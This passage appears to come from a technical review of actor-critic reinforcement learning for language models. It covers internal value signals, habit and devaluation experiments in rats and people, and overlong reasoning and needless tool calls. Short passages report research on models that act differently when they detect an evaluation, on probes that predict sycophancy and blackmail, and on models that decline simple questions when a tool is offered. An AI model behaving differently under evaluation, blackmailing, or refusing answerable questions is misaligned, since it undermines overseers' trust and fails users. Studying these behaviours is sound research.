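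*T1* reports trying GRPO on terminal tasks before settling on PPO. On long, difficult tasks, every attempt in a group often failed, so the policy learned nothing from them. Each group also needed several attempts at the same task, which left less of the budget for different tasks. One slow attempt held up the rest, since GRPO can't compare a group until every attempt ends. The paper's view is that a group can replace a critic using few resources on short tasks, but needs many more as tasks get longer.

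Wei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about compute. In their runs on terminal tasks, generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's computing time, so it was worthwhile to learn more from each attempt. A critic was worth the compute it required when the computing budget was small, but with a large budget GRPO matched PPO using less compute.

Other work tries to make the critic use less compute or give steadier estimates. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues train two small critics instead of one large one. Two copies of the same pretrained model gave nearly identical estimates, so each critic trains on a different half of the answers to every prompt, and the algorithm averages their estimates. A pair of 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, though a single critic of that size couldn't. With that policy, the method scored about 3 points higher than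 both GRPO and standard PPO, and it used 20% less peak memory than standard PPO. Some of the gain comes from ignoring the fifth of tokens on which the two critics agree most closely.

Larger critics gave better policies in that work, although Shan and colleagues found that larger critics were no more accurate. The two results don't directly conflict, because the first concerns the final score of a policy trained alongside a pair of critics that also keep training, while Shan and colleagues measured a single critic's error on a fixed policy.

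*EasyPPO* (2026) focuses on keeping the critic stable and warms it up for 30 rounds. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses only one answer per prompt, so there is no group of answers to average. It studies the range of values the critic can output and whether the critic benefits from seeing information that defines the reward.

Individual steps can also get their own credit without a trained critic. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes GiGPO, a method for agents that finds situations reached by several attempts and compares what each attempt did next. In the key-and-door example, it would compare all the attempts that reached K and credit the ones that opened the door. This works only if attempts revisit the same situations, which is common in a simple game and rare in free-form text. The method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) computes its baseline from the policy's internal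 activations, and it did better overall than PPO with a separate critic.

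## Does a policy network form its own estimate of worth?

A policy's action probabilities don't determine the value of a state, but the activations that produce them might include an estimate of future reward, formed as the network learned to act. Such an estimate would be an internal value signal, a pattern of activations that predicts success even though no value head uses it.

Researchers usually look for an estimate of worth in a policy network with a probe, a small model that learns to predict some quantity from the network's activations while the network stays fixed. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that quantity. Other evidence is needed to show whether the network uses that information, and whether it uses it as an estimate of worth.

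### What a game-playing policy keeps

Agents that learn video games from random weights are the simplest case because they have no earlier training on text. Garcin and colleagues compared the features of such agents using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a network's features don't help predict the return, their mutual information with the return is zero. The table shows how mutual information changes when the policy and critic have separate networks instead of sharing one.

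| What the features help an observer predict | Policy's own network | Critic's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which observation follows which | −96% | +324% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

Information about return is relevant to how much a situation is worth. Information about which observation follows which is closer to an action's purpose, because a means gets its worth from what comes after it.

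The match is loose, though, because two consecutive video frames resemble each other for many reasons, such as an unchanged background, and the measure counts all of them. The critic's 324% gain therefore doesn't mean the critic represents which reward lies ahead. In the assembly-line example, it may represent only how many parts are left.

A pure value estimate would also be little help in choosing actions. In the key-and-door example, V(K) is 0.5 whether the agent is about to open the door or leave. Garcin and colleagues similarly point out that on the assembly line, an agent with only the critic's ideal features would do best to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

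Garcin and colleagues found that the 37% rise came from a change in the agent's observations, which carried more information about return, rather than from the policy learning to predict returns for itself. They calculated what share of this information survives in the policy's features, and it was about the same with separate networks as with a shared one. For example, if the images carry 1 unit of information about return and the features keep 40% of it, the features hold 0.4 units. If the images come to carry 1.37 units and the features still keep 40%, they hold 0.55, a rise of 37% with no improvement in the network.

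The two networks shared no weights, so the critic could influence the policy only through its advantage estimates. These apparently led the agent into situations whose images contain more information about the return. The critic didn't make the policy any better at extracting worth from those images.

Engineers can also deliberately train a policy to estimate worth. Phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO, periodically trains the policy network to predict returns through an extra output, while penalizing changes to its action probabilities. Garcin and colleagues found that this step improved agents' scores only when it used large and varied batches. Otherwise, the policy may absorb value information that is specific to the training levels and do worse on new ones.

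### Predicting success from a language model's activations

A language model has already learned far more when it starts reinforcement learning. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) gives a reason to expect that this includes an estimate of worth. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, log-probabilities track Q − V, so a capable policy might compute both Q and V. The paper offers this as motivation rather than proof, and the motivation is fairly weak because the policy needs only the difference.

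Xu and colleagues' probe is a two-layer network that takes the hidden state at one layer of the model and predicts the chance of success. They trained it with temporal-difference errors, as one might train a critic. They then removed its inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The predictions were about as good with 1% of the inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining entries of the hidden state value neurons.

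After the model had read the question but before it wrote anything, the probe's predictions were moderately accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. At the last token of a finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

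A probe like this can serve as a critic. The method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* uses the model's activations on the question and on its reasoning, along with the entropy of its token choices, to fit a linear regression that predicts the average score of other answers to the same question. During training, the model answers each question twice, and the baseline for one answer is computed from the activations of the other, which keeps the update unbiased.

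Before any policy training, the method's developers compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the policy, for four policies of up to 120 billion parameters. The probe was competitive and often more accurate, but it also used the finished reasoning and the entropy, which the critic in that comparison was not given. Both produced one estimate per question, so the comparison tests how well they predict this policy's chance of solving a question, not how well they judge the worth of a particular step. Matching a critic is also a modest standard, because language-model critics often fail to distinguish one step from the next.

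Worth may be easier to read from a policy's activations than from its probabilities. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained from the same language models. One puts a linear head on the hidden state. The other uses the log-ratio between the trained model's probabilities and a reference model's, the quantity from which Oh and colleagues inferred advantages. The log-ratio depended more on exact wording and usually ranked answers less accurately when they were paraphrased or translated, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Because both kinds were trained to predict preferences, the comparison shows how well each readout generalizes but doesn't show what an ordinary policy contains.

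A model can rank answers it cannot produce. In one experiment, a log-ratio model trained to tell valid round trips through a graph from invalid ones was right 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but it never generated a valid trip itself.

### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and gets only +1 or −1 in reply. They took the next paragraph after the player discovers the rule and subtracted the average activation on the words before the text satisfies the rule from the average on the words after. If the rule is to include a dash, for instance, they compared the words before the dash with the words after it. Averaging the difference over all the conversations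 gives the value axis.

Jiang and colleagues scored new text by measuring how closely its activations point along this axis. On rules they hadn't used to build the axis, the score separated words before success from words after it with an AUC above 0.95. Words after success always come later in the paragraph, so part of the difference might reflect position, and they acknowledge that the axis could include accidental components. On competition mathematics problems, the score was also higher when the model said its answer was correct, and it fell just before phrases such as "Wait" that signal a change of course. On programming problems, it was higher for correct solutions than for versions with bugs.

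To test for a causal effect, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations at every token. Steering toward high value made the model backtrack in fewer of its answers and write shorter code with fewer comments. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects.

Their experiment with preferences bears most directly on training without a critic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with no critic and no value term in its objective. Jiang and colleagues used it to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. The favored word had the highest score on the value axis in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. Its score also rose in ordinary sentences, by about 24 times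 as much as the scores of words the copy had not learned to prefer.

A policy that never had a critic had therefore come to carry a sign of which behavior its training favored. The sign was unreliable, since another word still scored highest in nearly two-thirds of trials. Training also favored the word directly, not as a means to something else, so the experiment doesn't show that a useful intermediate step would carry the same sign.

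### Value, difficulty or confidence?

Before a model has written anything, the value V of a question is the policy's chance of answering it correctly, which is also a measure of how difficult the question is for that policy. It matters whether a probe has found the model's own estimate of that chance or some property of the question that correlates with it.

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, question length predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.62, against 0.67 for the value neurons. For the smallest of their models, length did better on both benchmarks (0.77 against 0.71 on mathematics and 0.65 against 0.63 on science questions). Since question length is not the model's own estimate of its chances, a signal can predict failure without being such an estimate.

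Within an answer, value can be separated from difficulty, because the question stays the same while the chance of success changes. Xu and colleagues measured these changes by sampling continuations from the end of each paragraph, and trained a second probe to predict them from the activations. They kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. The correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers, and 0.15 when they included changes as small as 0.1. Choosing the continuation the probe scored highest out of four at each paragraph break gave an average accuracy of 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The activations seem to hold some information about individual steps, although much of it is weak.

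Confidence is harder to distinguish from value. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V and well-calibrated confidence are both the probability of being right. Jiang and colleagues interpret their axis as the model's confidence in the text it is producing. After DPO, the favored word scored higher in the model's own reply but not in the user's list of options. Steering its score upward in the list did not make the model choose it more often, so the model doesn't seem to pick the option with the highest score. The word's higher score in the reply may partly reflect that training made the model more likely to write it.

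Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, describe a related direction that apparently represents more than confidence. They trained language models in mazes made of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations, and defined the direction as the difference in activations between moves that led to reward and moves that led to punishment. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, activations along this direction were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, even when the model was equally confident in both.

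*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether such a direction measures the value of an outcome. In the paper's text maze, an unavoidable wind carries the agent onto a tile worth +15 or −15. In half the episodes, the environment announces this three moves ahead. After the agent lands, the environment reports the change in score in every episode, so the agent then has the same information about the outcome with or without the announcement. A direction that measured the outcome's value should give the same reading in both cases.

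The reading depended heavily on the announcement, but not on whether the report was a number or a sentence. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to announced episodes separated good outcomes from bad with an AUC of 0.83 in other announced episodes, but only 0.58 in unannounced ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the earlier announcement in an episode's record with its opposite, leaving the actual landing and all the moves unchanged, the gap in the reading between good and bad outcomes reversed on average.

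A temporal-difference error would not behave like this either. It would appear when the outcome was announced, not at the landing, whereas announced outcomes were easier to read after the landing. The direction is related to value, but two identical outcomes can get different readings depending on how they were revealed. Anyone using it to measure worth would need to control for that.

### Was it there before reinforcement learning?

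Several results suggest that much of this machinery exists before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B and in two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. They selected the top 1% of neurons in each model. About 45% of the neurons selected in the original model were also selected in each trained model, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

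Han and colleagues report the same for their direction. Steering with it made models write as if things were going badly, with more refusals, more doubt and excessive backtracking, even in models that had never seen the maze. Most of these effects persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. Training on text is a plausible cause, because registering whether a writer is succeeding helps a model predict the next sentence of a worked solution or an argument. People who have gone wrong tend to write different things next. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found signals of temporal-difference learning in Llama 3 70B while it worked on reinforcement learning tasks set out in its prompt.

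*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a fixed set of interpretable features in a model's activations as it trains on mathematics. It finds that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens a few features that produce layout, such as breaks between steps and markers around the final answer. Steering the original model along those features recovered about 80% of the improvement in performance. Apparently, this kind of training mostly makes the model readier to use abilities it already had, which leaves little need for a new estimate of worth.

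The origin of the value axis is less certain, because Jiang and colleagues did not study whether it comes from pretraining or post-training. After post-training, real user requests with a narrow format, such as extracting a figure from a passage, scored high and politically sensitive questions scored low. The base model showed neither tendency.

Li and colleagues took all their measurements both before and after training Qwen3-4B in a maze. They trained it with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't use a critic.

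| Measurement in Qwen3-4B | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share in predicting the reward still to come | 3% | 38% |
| Reduction in the effect of good or bad news when the direction is removed | 2% | 19% |
| Share of the direction's accuracy that survives without an announcement | 24% | 40% |

The top row bears most directly on this section's question. Li and colleagues predicted the remaining reward from several quantities, including the agent's position and how surprising the text was, and measured how much the direction added. It added almost nothing at first, but after training it accounted for more than a third of what the predictors together could explain. The policy, trained without a critic, had connected an existing representation of things going well to the actual reward in its environment.

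The evidence comes from a single training run. A second run with a smaller batch and a longer schedule, which had learned less by the same point, gave a share of about 9%. Li and colleagues also had no matched run with a critic, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a critic would have left a stronger or weaker signal in the policy.

### Does the network rely on it?

A network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the network does, so researchers test whether the information matters by removing it and seeing what changes. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model normally solves 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random, or chosen by Wanda, a standard method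 for ranking parts of a network by importance.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda's choice zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on two other reasoning benchmarks, by 40 and 16 points, but changed accuracy on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a hint that the neurons have a special connection with reward.

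They call the evidence preliminary and raise two serious doubts. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also have very large activations, in which case zeroing them would disrupt almost any computation. They checked several known types of unusually large activations and weights, and zeroing those in layer 2 lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This reduces the second concern but doesn't eliminate it. They also credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

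The contrast with factual recall has another possible explanation. A solution to a competition problem runs to hundreds of tokens, and one garbled step can ruin it, while recalling a fact may take three or four tokens. General damage to the network would therefore hurt reasoning more than recall, even if the neurons had nothing to do with reward.

The causal evidence for the value axis comes from steering, which shows that the model responds when someone pushes its activations along the axis, but not that the model depends on the axis when nobody interferes. Li and colleagues tested both in Qwen3-4B before maze training. A push of the size that bad news naturally causes changed 3.8% of the agent's moves, while equally large pushes in random directions changed at most 1%. Yet announcing bad news changed about 41% of moves. When they removed the axis at one layer, behavior after good and bad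 announcements still differed by 0.303, compared with 0.313 with the axis intact, so the news was evidently affecting the agent's choices by some other path.

After maze training, the agent depended more on the direction. Removing it at three layers shrank the difference between responses to good and bad news by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The percentage rose partly because the trained agent responded less to the news, with a difference of 0.11 instead of 0.24. But the absolute reduction also grew, from 0.004 to 0.022, and removing random directions didn't have the same effect. Four-fifths of the difference remained, but Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the agent chooses its move, so the network may have recovered the information from earlier tokens.

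In CoinRun, the critic's estimate of worth peaked at a wall that the policy ran past, although both used the same image-processing layers. An estimate inside the policy's own network could in principle be just as disconnected from its actions, so it might not reveal the policy's goals.

### What counts as success

The probes described so far learned from scores that someone chose. Xu and colleagues used right answers, and the baseline probe used passes from an automatic checker. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) fits a separate linear probe for each of 18 behaviors, including sycophancy and blackmail, to predict how strongly a judge model will later rate a conversation for that behavior. These probes worked well enough to guide a search for conversations in which a model misbehaves. A probe that predicts blackmail shows where a conversation is heading, but it doesn't show that the model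 was pursuing blackmail or that anyone had rewarded the model for it.

The same holds for instrumental worth. If the door leads to both the gem and the way out, a probe fitted to predict getting the gem and one fitted to predict escaping would give the same reading in every state. As with the critic, neither probe could show which outcome training had rewarded.

A direction such as the value axis depends less on an outside label, because it comes from a contrast between doing well and not yet doing well, but that generality makes it a poor guide to purpose. When Jiang and colleagues told their DPO-trained copies to use the favored word in naming parts of a program, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did under steering toward high value. Words they had not learned to prefer made little difference, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to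 use it. A preference for a word such as "grapefruit" has no bearing on whether a program works. Training seems to have linked the word to a general boost in confidence that was not limited to the word game where the model learned the preference.

Jiang and colleagues also examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to write differently when it detected an evaluation. The model scored higher on the value axis in evaluations than in ordinary use. They suggest that it may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluation tasks may simply have clearer criteria for success. The higher score is consistent with either explanation.

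## Does a learned behaviour stop when its purpose is gone?

Information about worth inside a policy network may not affect what the policy does. Psychologists who study animals test directly whether an action depends on the worth of its outcome, by removing that worth and watching whether the animal stops.

### The devaluation test

In the usual version, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the same food without the lever and make the rat ill, so that it comes to dislike the food. Finally, they return it to the lever but deliver no food. If presses still produced food, the rat could learn by tasting it that pressing had become pointless. Without the food, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

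*Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) describes two controls that the test needs. A second group of rats gets the food and the illness at separate times, so illness alone can't explain a difference between the groups. The experimenters also offer the food freely to check that the first group has turned against it.

If the rat presses less, its action was goal-directed, meaning it pressed to get the outcome it expected. If it keeps pressing, psychologists usually call the action a habit. Rats sometimes keep pressing after overtraining, which is far more practice than the task requires.

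*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in people through overtraining, all of which failed. It also describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy volunteers did, but they knew less about which response earned which outcome. When told that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than the volunteers did.

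An animal can also fail the test while planning every action. Garrett and colleagues simulated an agent that always works out where an action leads and what the result is worth, but must also infer which of several situations it is in. If the illness happened in a different place from the lever training, the agent tended to treat it as belonging to another situation with its own rules. It then pressed as often as an agent that had never associated the food with illness, even though it refused the food when offered it directly. An agent that stops pressing must therefore be using knowledge of the outcome, but one that continues may have a habit or may have inferred that the food causes illness only in another situation.

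### Silencing the evaluator in a rat

The brain may contain something like an actor and a critic, both in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals select actions. *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008) reviews evidence that the lower part, the ventral striatum, learns values as a critic does, while the dorsolateral striatum selects actions as an actor does. On this view, dopamine carries the temporal-difference error to both. Silencing the ventral striatum should then prevent a rat from learning a skill but do much less harm once the rat has learned it.

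*Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2007) describes almost exactly this experiment. Rats in a Y-shaped maze chose between a box that smelled of cocoa, where they got food, and one that smelled of cumin, where they didn't. They had 20 trials a day for three days and a 20-trial test on the fourth. Some rats received muscimol, which temporarily stops neurons from firing, in either the ventral or the dorsal striatum. Others received AP-5, which blocks a common way for connections between neurons to change.

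| Treatment | In the ventral striatum | In the dorsal striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Muscimol on the three training days, nothing at the test | Still impaired at the test | Recovered, from 54% correct on day three to 83% at the test |
| AP-5 on the three training days, nothing at the test | Still impaired at the test | No effect |
| Muscimol at the test only | Mildly impaired | Mildly impaired |

The rats with a silenced dorsal striatum had been choosing almost at random, but in the first five trials without the drug they matched the untreated rats at 87%. They had evidently learned the task while drugged but couldn't show it. The rats with a silenced ventral striatum had not learned it.

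The evaluator in this experiment therefore mattered somewhat for acting, but more for learning. The groups were small, with five to eleven rats each.

The ventral and dorsal striatum also match a critic and an actor only loosely. An actor has to learn, but blocking changes in the dorsal striatum did not impair the rats. Atallah and colleagues therefore call the ventral striatum a "director", which learns the task and steers the dorsal striatum without training it. They never devalued the food, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rats' choices were habits.

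### Stored values or mere repetition

Researchers have long disagreed about what an animal with a habit has stored. On one account, it has stored values. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* explains that a "model-free" learner remembers how much reward an action has brought and doesn't consult any knowledge of what the action will bring now. In the key-and-door example, the agent would remember that taking the key is worth about 0.9. That value stays high after the door becomes worthless, so the agent still takes the key.

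Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that habits need no stored value at all. Their model gives every action in a situation a habit strength H, which changes after each choice:

H_new(a) = H(a) + α·(1 − H(a)) if the animal took action a

H_new(a) = H(a) − α·H(a) if it took another action

Reward doesn't appear in either line. With α at 0.1, ten repetitions raise a habit's strength from 0 to 0.65 whether or not they are rewarded. A separate goal-directed part of the model learns how much of each outcome an action produces and multiplies that by what the outcome is currently worth. A third part sets the weight of each of the other two.

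Reward still matters at the start, because the goal-directed part keeps selecting the rewarded action, and the repetition builds the habit. When the experimenter devalues the food, the goal-directed part adjusts at once, but the habit strength does not change. If the habit has enough weight by then, the rat keeps pressing.

Experiments on people give this idea some support. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made a response independently of how much it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and their strength was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* fits models to people's choices and similarly finds that habits grew only with repetition.

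Defenders of stored values can reply that the classic devaluation results fit both accounts. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that in both, people act on the past instead of on their current goals. Reward and repetition also normally go together, since animals repeat what is rewarded. And devaluation studies may not measure a tendency to repeat oneself. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* finds such a tendency but distinguishes it from the associations usually found in those studies. De Wit's five failures are a problem for both accounts, which predict that practice strengthens habits.

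A policy network fits neither account exactly. Its logits resemble habit strengths because they are preferences rather than forecasts of reward. But they grow by adding up advantages, so repeating an action that gets no credit leaves them unchanged.

### The key after the door becomes worthless

After five updates, the policy from the earlier table takes the key with probability 0.97, and the critic's estimate V(K) is 0.993. The engineers then stop training, and opening the door no longer earns any reward.

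The policy still takes the key 97% of the time, because the calculation of π(a|s) doesn't use the door's reward. An agent that chooses by stored action values also takes it, because its stored values are 0.894 for the key and 0 for walking on. Only an agent that works out the consequences afresh no longer prefers the key. It computes 0.9 × 0 for the key and 0 for walking on, so the slightest penalty for taking the key would make it walk on.

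So the devaluation test can't distinguish a stored preference from a stored value, but letting both agents keep learning does. The second agent gets no reward for opening the door and lowers its value for opening it. Its value for the key then falls too, and its preference disappears even if taking the key carries no penalty. What happens to the policy depends on how it trains.

### Training continues without a critic

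Suppose the policy trains with REINFORCE or GRPO and taking the key carries no penalty. Every attempt now scores 0. The true advantage of every action is also 0, so the average update is zero and the policy keeps taking the key.

With GRPO, each group's update is also zero. REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as its baseline has slightly noisier updates, because that average stays above zero for a while and every attempt scores below it. The baseline's effect on the updates averages to zero, so the learned behaviour may drift but isn't systematically removed.

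### Training continues with a critic

A critic can strengthen the habit of taking the key for a while after the door stops giving a reward. At λ = 0, the temporal-difference error is 0.9·V(K) − V(S) for taking the key and −V(S) for walking on. The difference, 0.9·V(K), stays positive until the critic's value for holding the key falls to zero.

In the table below, the critic's error halves after each update, and the policy uses the natural gradient with the same step size as before.

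| Updates since the door became worthless | Critic's V(K) | Log-odds of taking the key | Probability of taking the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 3.642 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 0.497 | 4.536 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.248 | 4.983 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.124 | 5.206 | 0.995 |
| Many | 0 | 5.430 | 0.996 |

After the key stops being useful, the policy becomes more likely to take it. Learning stops when the critic's estimate reaches zero, because every temporal-difference error is then zero. The critic no longer contains any sign that the key was ever useful, even though the policy takes it more often than before.

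In K, both actions produce the same prediction error, −V(K). The resulting policy updates cancel on average, so the policy also keeps opening the door.

The size of the extra push depends on λ. With one step between the key and the door, the gap is 0.9·(1 − λ)·V(K), so at λ = 0.95 it is a twentieth of its size at λ = 0, and the probability rises only from 0.974 to 0.977. At λ = 1 there is no push. The gap can be much larger in longer tasks. With n steps between the key and the door and no discount, it is V(K)·(1 − λⁿ) if the critic's estimate stays the same throughout. For 100 steps at λ = 0.95, that is 99% of V(K).

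The result also depends on the exact learning rule. In an older rule given by Takahashi and colleagues, the same error changes the critic's value for a state and the actor's tendency to take the action it has just chosen. Its tendencies to take other actions don't change to compensate, so a disappointment does weaken the habit. But if the actor and critic learn at the same rate, the actor's tendencies in a state lose only as much, in total, as the critic's value for that state. In K that is 0.993. Even if the log-odds of opening the door fell by that full amount, from 5 to about 4, the agent would still open it 98% of the time.

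### A cost or an entropy bonus

The outcome changes if taking the key carries a small penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the log-odds of taking the key start at 5.43. The natural gradient subtracts 0.1 from the log-odds at each update, so after about 54 updates the policy is equally likely to take the key or walk on. The ordinary gradient, with a step size of 1, needs about 1,200 updates because it shrinks with the probability of the rarer action, and the policy at first walks on only once in about 230 attempts. A strong habit is therefore slow to disappear even when training penalizes it.

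An entropy bonus also weakens the habit, even if the behaviour carries no penalty. With the natural gradient and a bonus weight of 0.01 applied separately in each state, the log-odds shrink by 1% per update. The probability falls to 0.94 after 69 updates and to about 0.51 after 500. The bonus pulls every preference toward even chances, but reward keeps reinforcing the useful ones and no longer reinforces the preference for the key.

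In neural networks, training on other tasks can also weaken a learned behaviour, because it changes the same weights. But the behaviour may survive, as in the maze agents that still went for blue diamonds after 3 million steps of training on red crosses.

### Long checking of easy answers

Language models that reason at length before answering show something similar. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 619 tokens when asked for 1 plus 2, where 17 would have been enough. It counted apples and fingers, moved along a number line and mentioned set theory. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 correctly added eight numbers in 272 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, also got the right answer but used 4,837 tokens and repeated all the steps more than once.

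These examples are extreme. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also describes a problem that DeepSeek-R1 solved efficiently in 45 steps. On an easy problem in the same paper, the model reached the answer in the first of 86 steps and spent the rest re-deriving or doubting it.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found the earliest step at which a model's trial answer matched its final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. These figures somewhat overstate the waste, because nobody could know at the time that the early answer would not change, and some checks do catch mistakes. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), however, models seldom wrote much after reaching the right answer to a graph problem. Instead, they made frequent checks along the way that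 achieved little.

Checking an easy sum serves no purpose if the model would be right anyway. But right-or-wrong scoring gives no reason to drop the check, because the answer gets the same score with or without it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, instead attributes much repeated checking to models that fail to recognize when they have reached a correct answer. In that case the check still has a purpose, and the fault lies in the model's judgment of its own work.

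The habit of long checking may not come from reinforcement learning either. A model can learn it by imitating another model's worked solutions, and none of these examples compares a model before and after reinforcement learning alone.

### Needless tool calls

The evidence on tools comes closer to showing that training causes the problem. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models school arithmetic problems they could usually solve unaided, with optional tools. Six open models averaged 0.86 tool calls per problem, and four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42. The comparison is rough, because those four ranged from 0.21 to 3.09 calls and differed in other ways.

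Zeng and colleagues' own training runs are more informative. When the reward depended only on the final answer, tool calls rose by 65% during training. When the reward also depended on how efficiently the model used its tools, calls fell by 67% for a seven-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. This matches the key-and-door calculation, which predicts that a habit persists unless it lowers the reward.

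The calls did some harm even before that. On the easy problems, the four models trained to use tools were 3.3 percentage points less accurate with tools than without, so calling a tool probably had a slightly negative advantage. But a group of answers that all get the same score provides no training signal, and easy questions produce many such groups. If the policy doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones well, a large benefit on the hard ones can also outweigh a small harm on the easy ones, much as the maze agent never learned when to stop collecting keys.

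### Telling the model that the step is pointless

A habit, strictly defined, is a fixed response to a cue, so words shouldn't affect it. Words do affect language models, but unevenly.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, varied the instructions on 2,250 tasks, some easy enough to solve directly and some nearly impossible without a tool. The table shows the total number of tool calls made by Qwen3-32B, an open model.

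| Instruction | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| No particular instruction | 2,404 |
| Use tools only if necessary | 2,394 |
| Tools are expensive, use them sparingly | 1,912 |
| Do not use any tools | 451 |

Telling the models to use tools only if necessary made almost no difference, although this instruction addresses pointless steps most directly. Forbidding tool use outright greatly reduced the calls but didn't end them. It also lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points across six models, because the models gave up calls they needed.

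A linear probe could predict whether a model needed a tool from its activations just before it replied, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. When Sun and colleagues used the probe's predictions to start replies with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. So the calls weren't fixed responses. The models mostly failed to use the information in their activations, which resembles the weak link between value signals and choices in the previous section.

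*ReasonIF* (2025) asked models to follow instructions while reasoning, such as a limit of five words. Many that followed instructions in their answers ignored them in their reasoning. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, report that explicit limits on reasoning either had no effect or reduced accuracy. Yet putting 15 questions into one prompt, with no request for brevity, cut the reasoning per question from about 2,950 tokens to 710 for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, and accuracy rose slightly. In one analysis, phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" fell from 21 occurrences to 1. Long checking seems to depend on the model being given a single question, as one would expect of a habit tied to a cue.

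An explicit instruction worked much better in experiments by Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They asked six models simple questions while offering a related tool that couldn't answer them. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, often because a model declined to answer, as though it could only talk about what the tool was for. The instruction explained that tools were optional and didn't restrict the model's own knowledge. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B, which had been calling the useless tool in 76% of trials, went from 38.0% to 83.6% correct. But GPT-OSS 20B also used the tool less on questions that needed it, down from 94% to 72%.

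None of these results is a devaluation test, because the instructions specify what the model should do without changing what the outcome is worth. A model trained to obey could stop calling tools when it reads "do not use any tools" without considering what the calls were for. A more informative test would be to tell the model that the calculator now returns random numbers and let it decide whether to keep using it.

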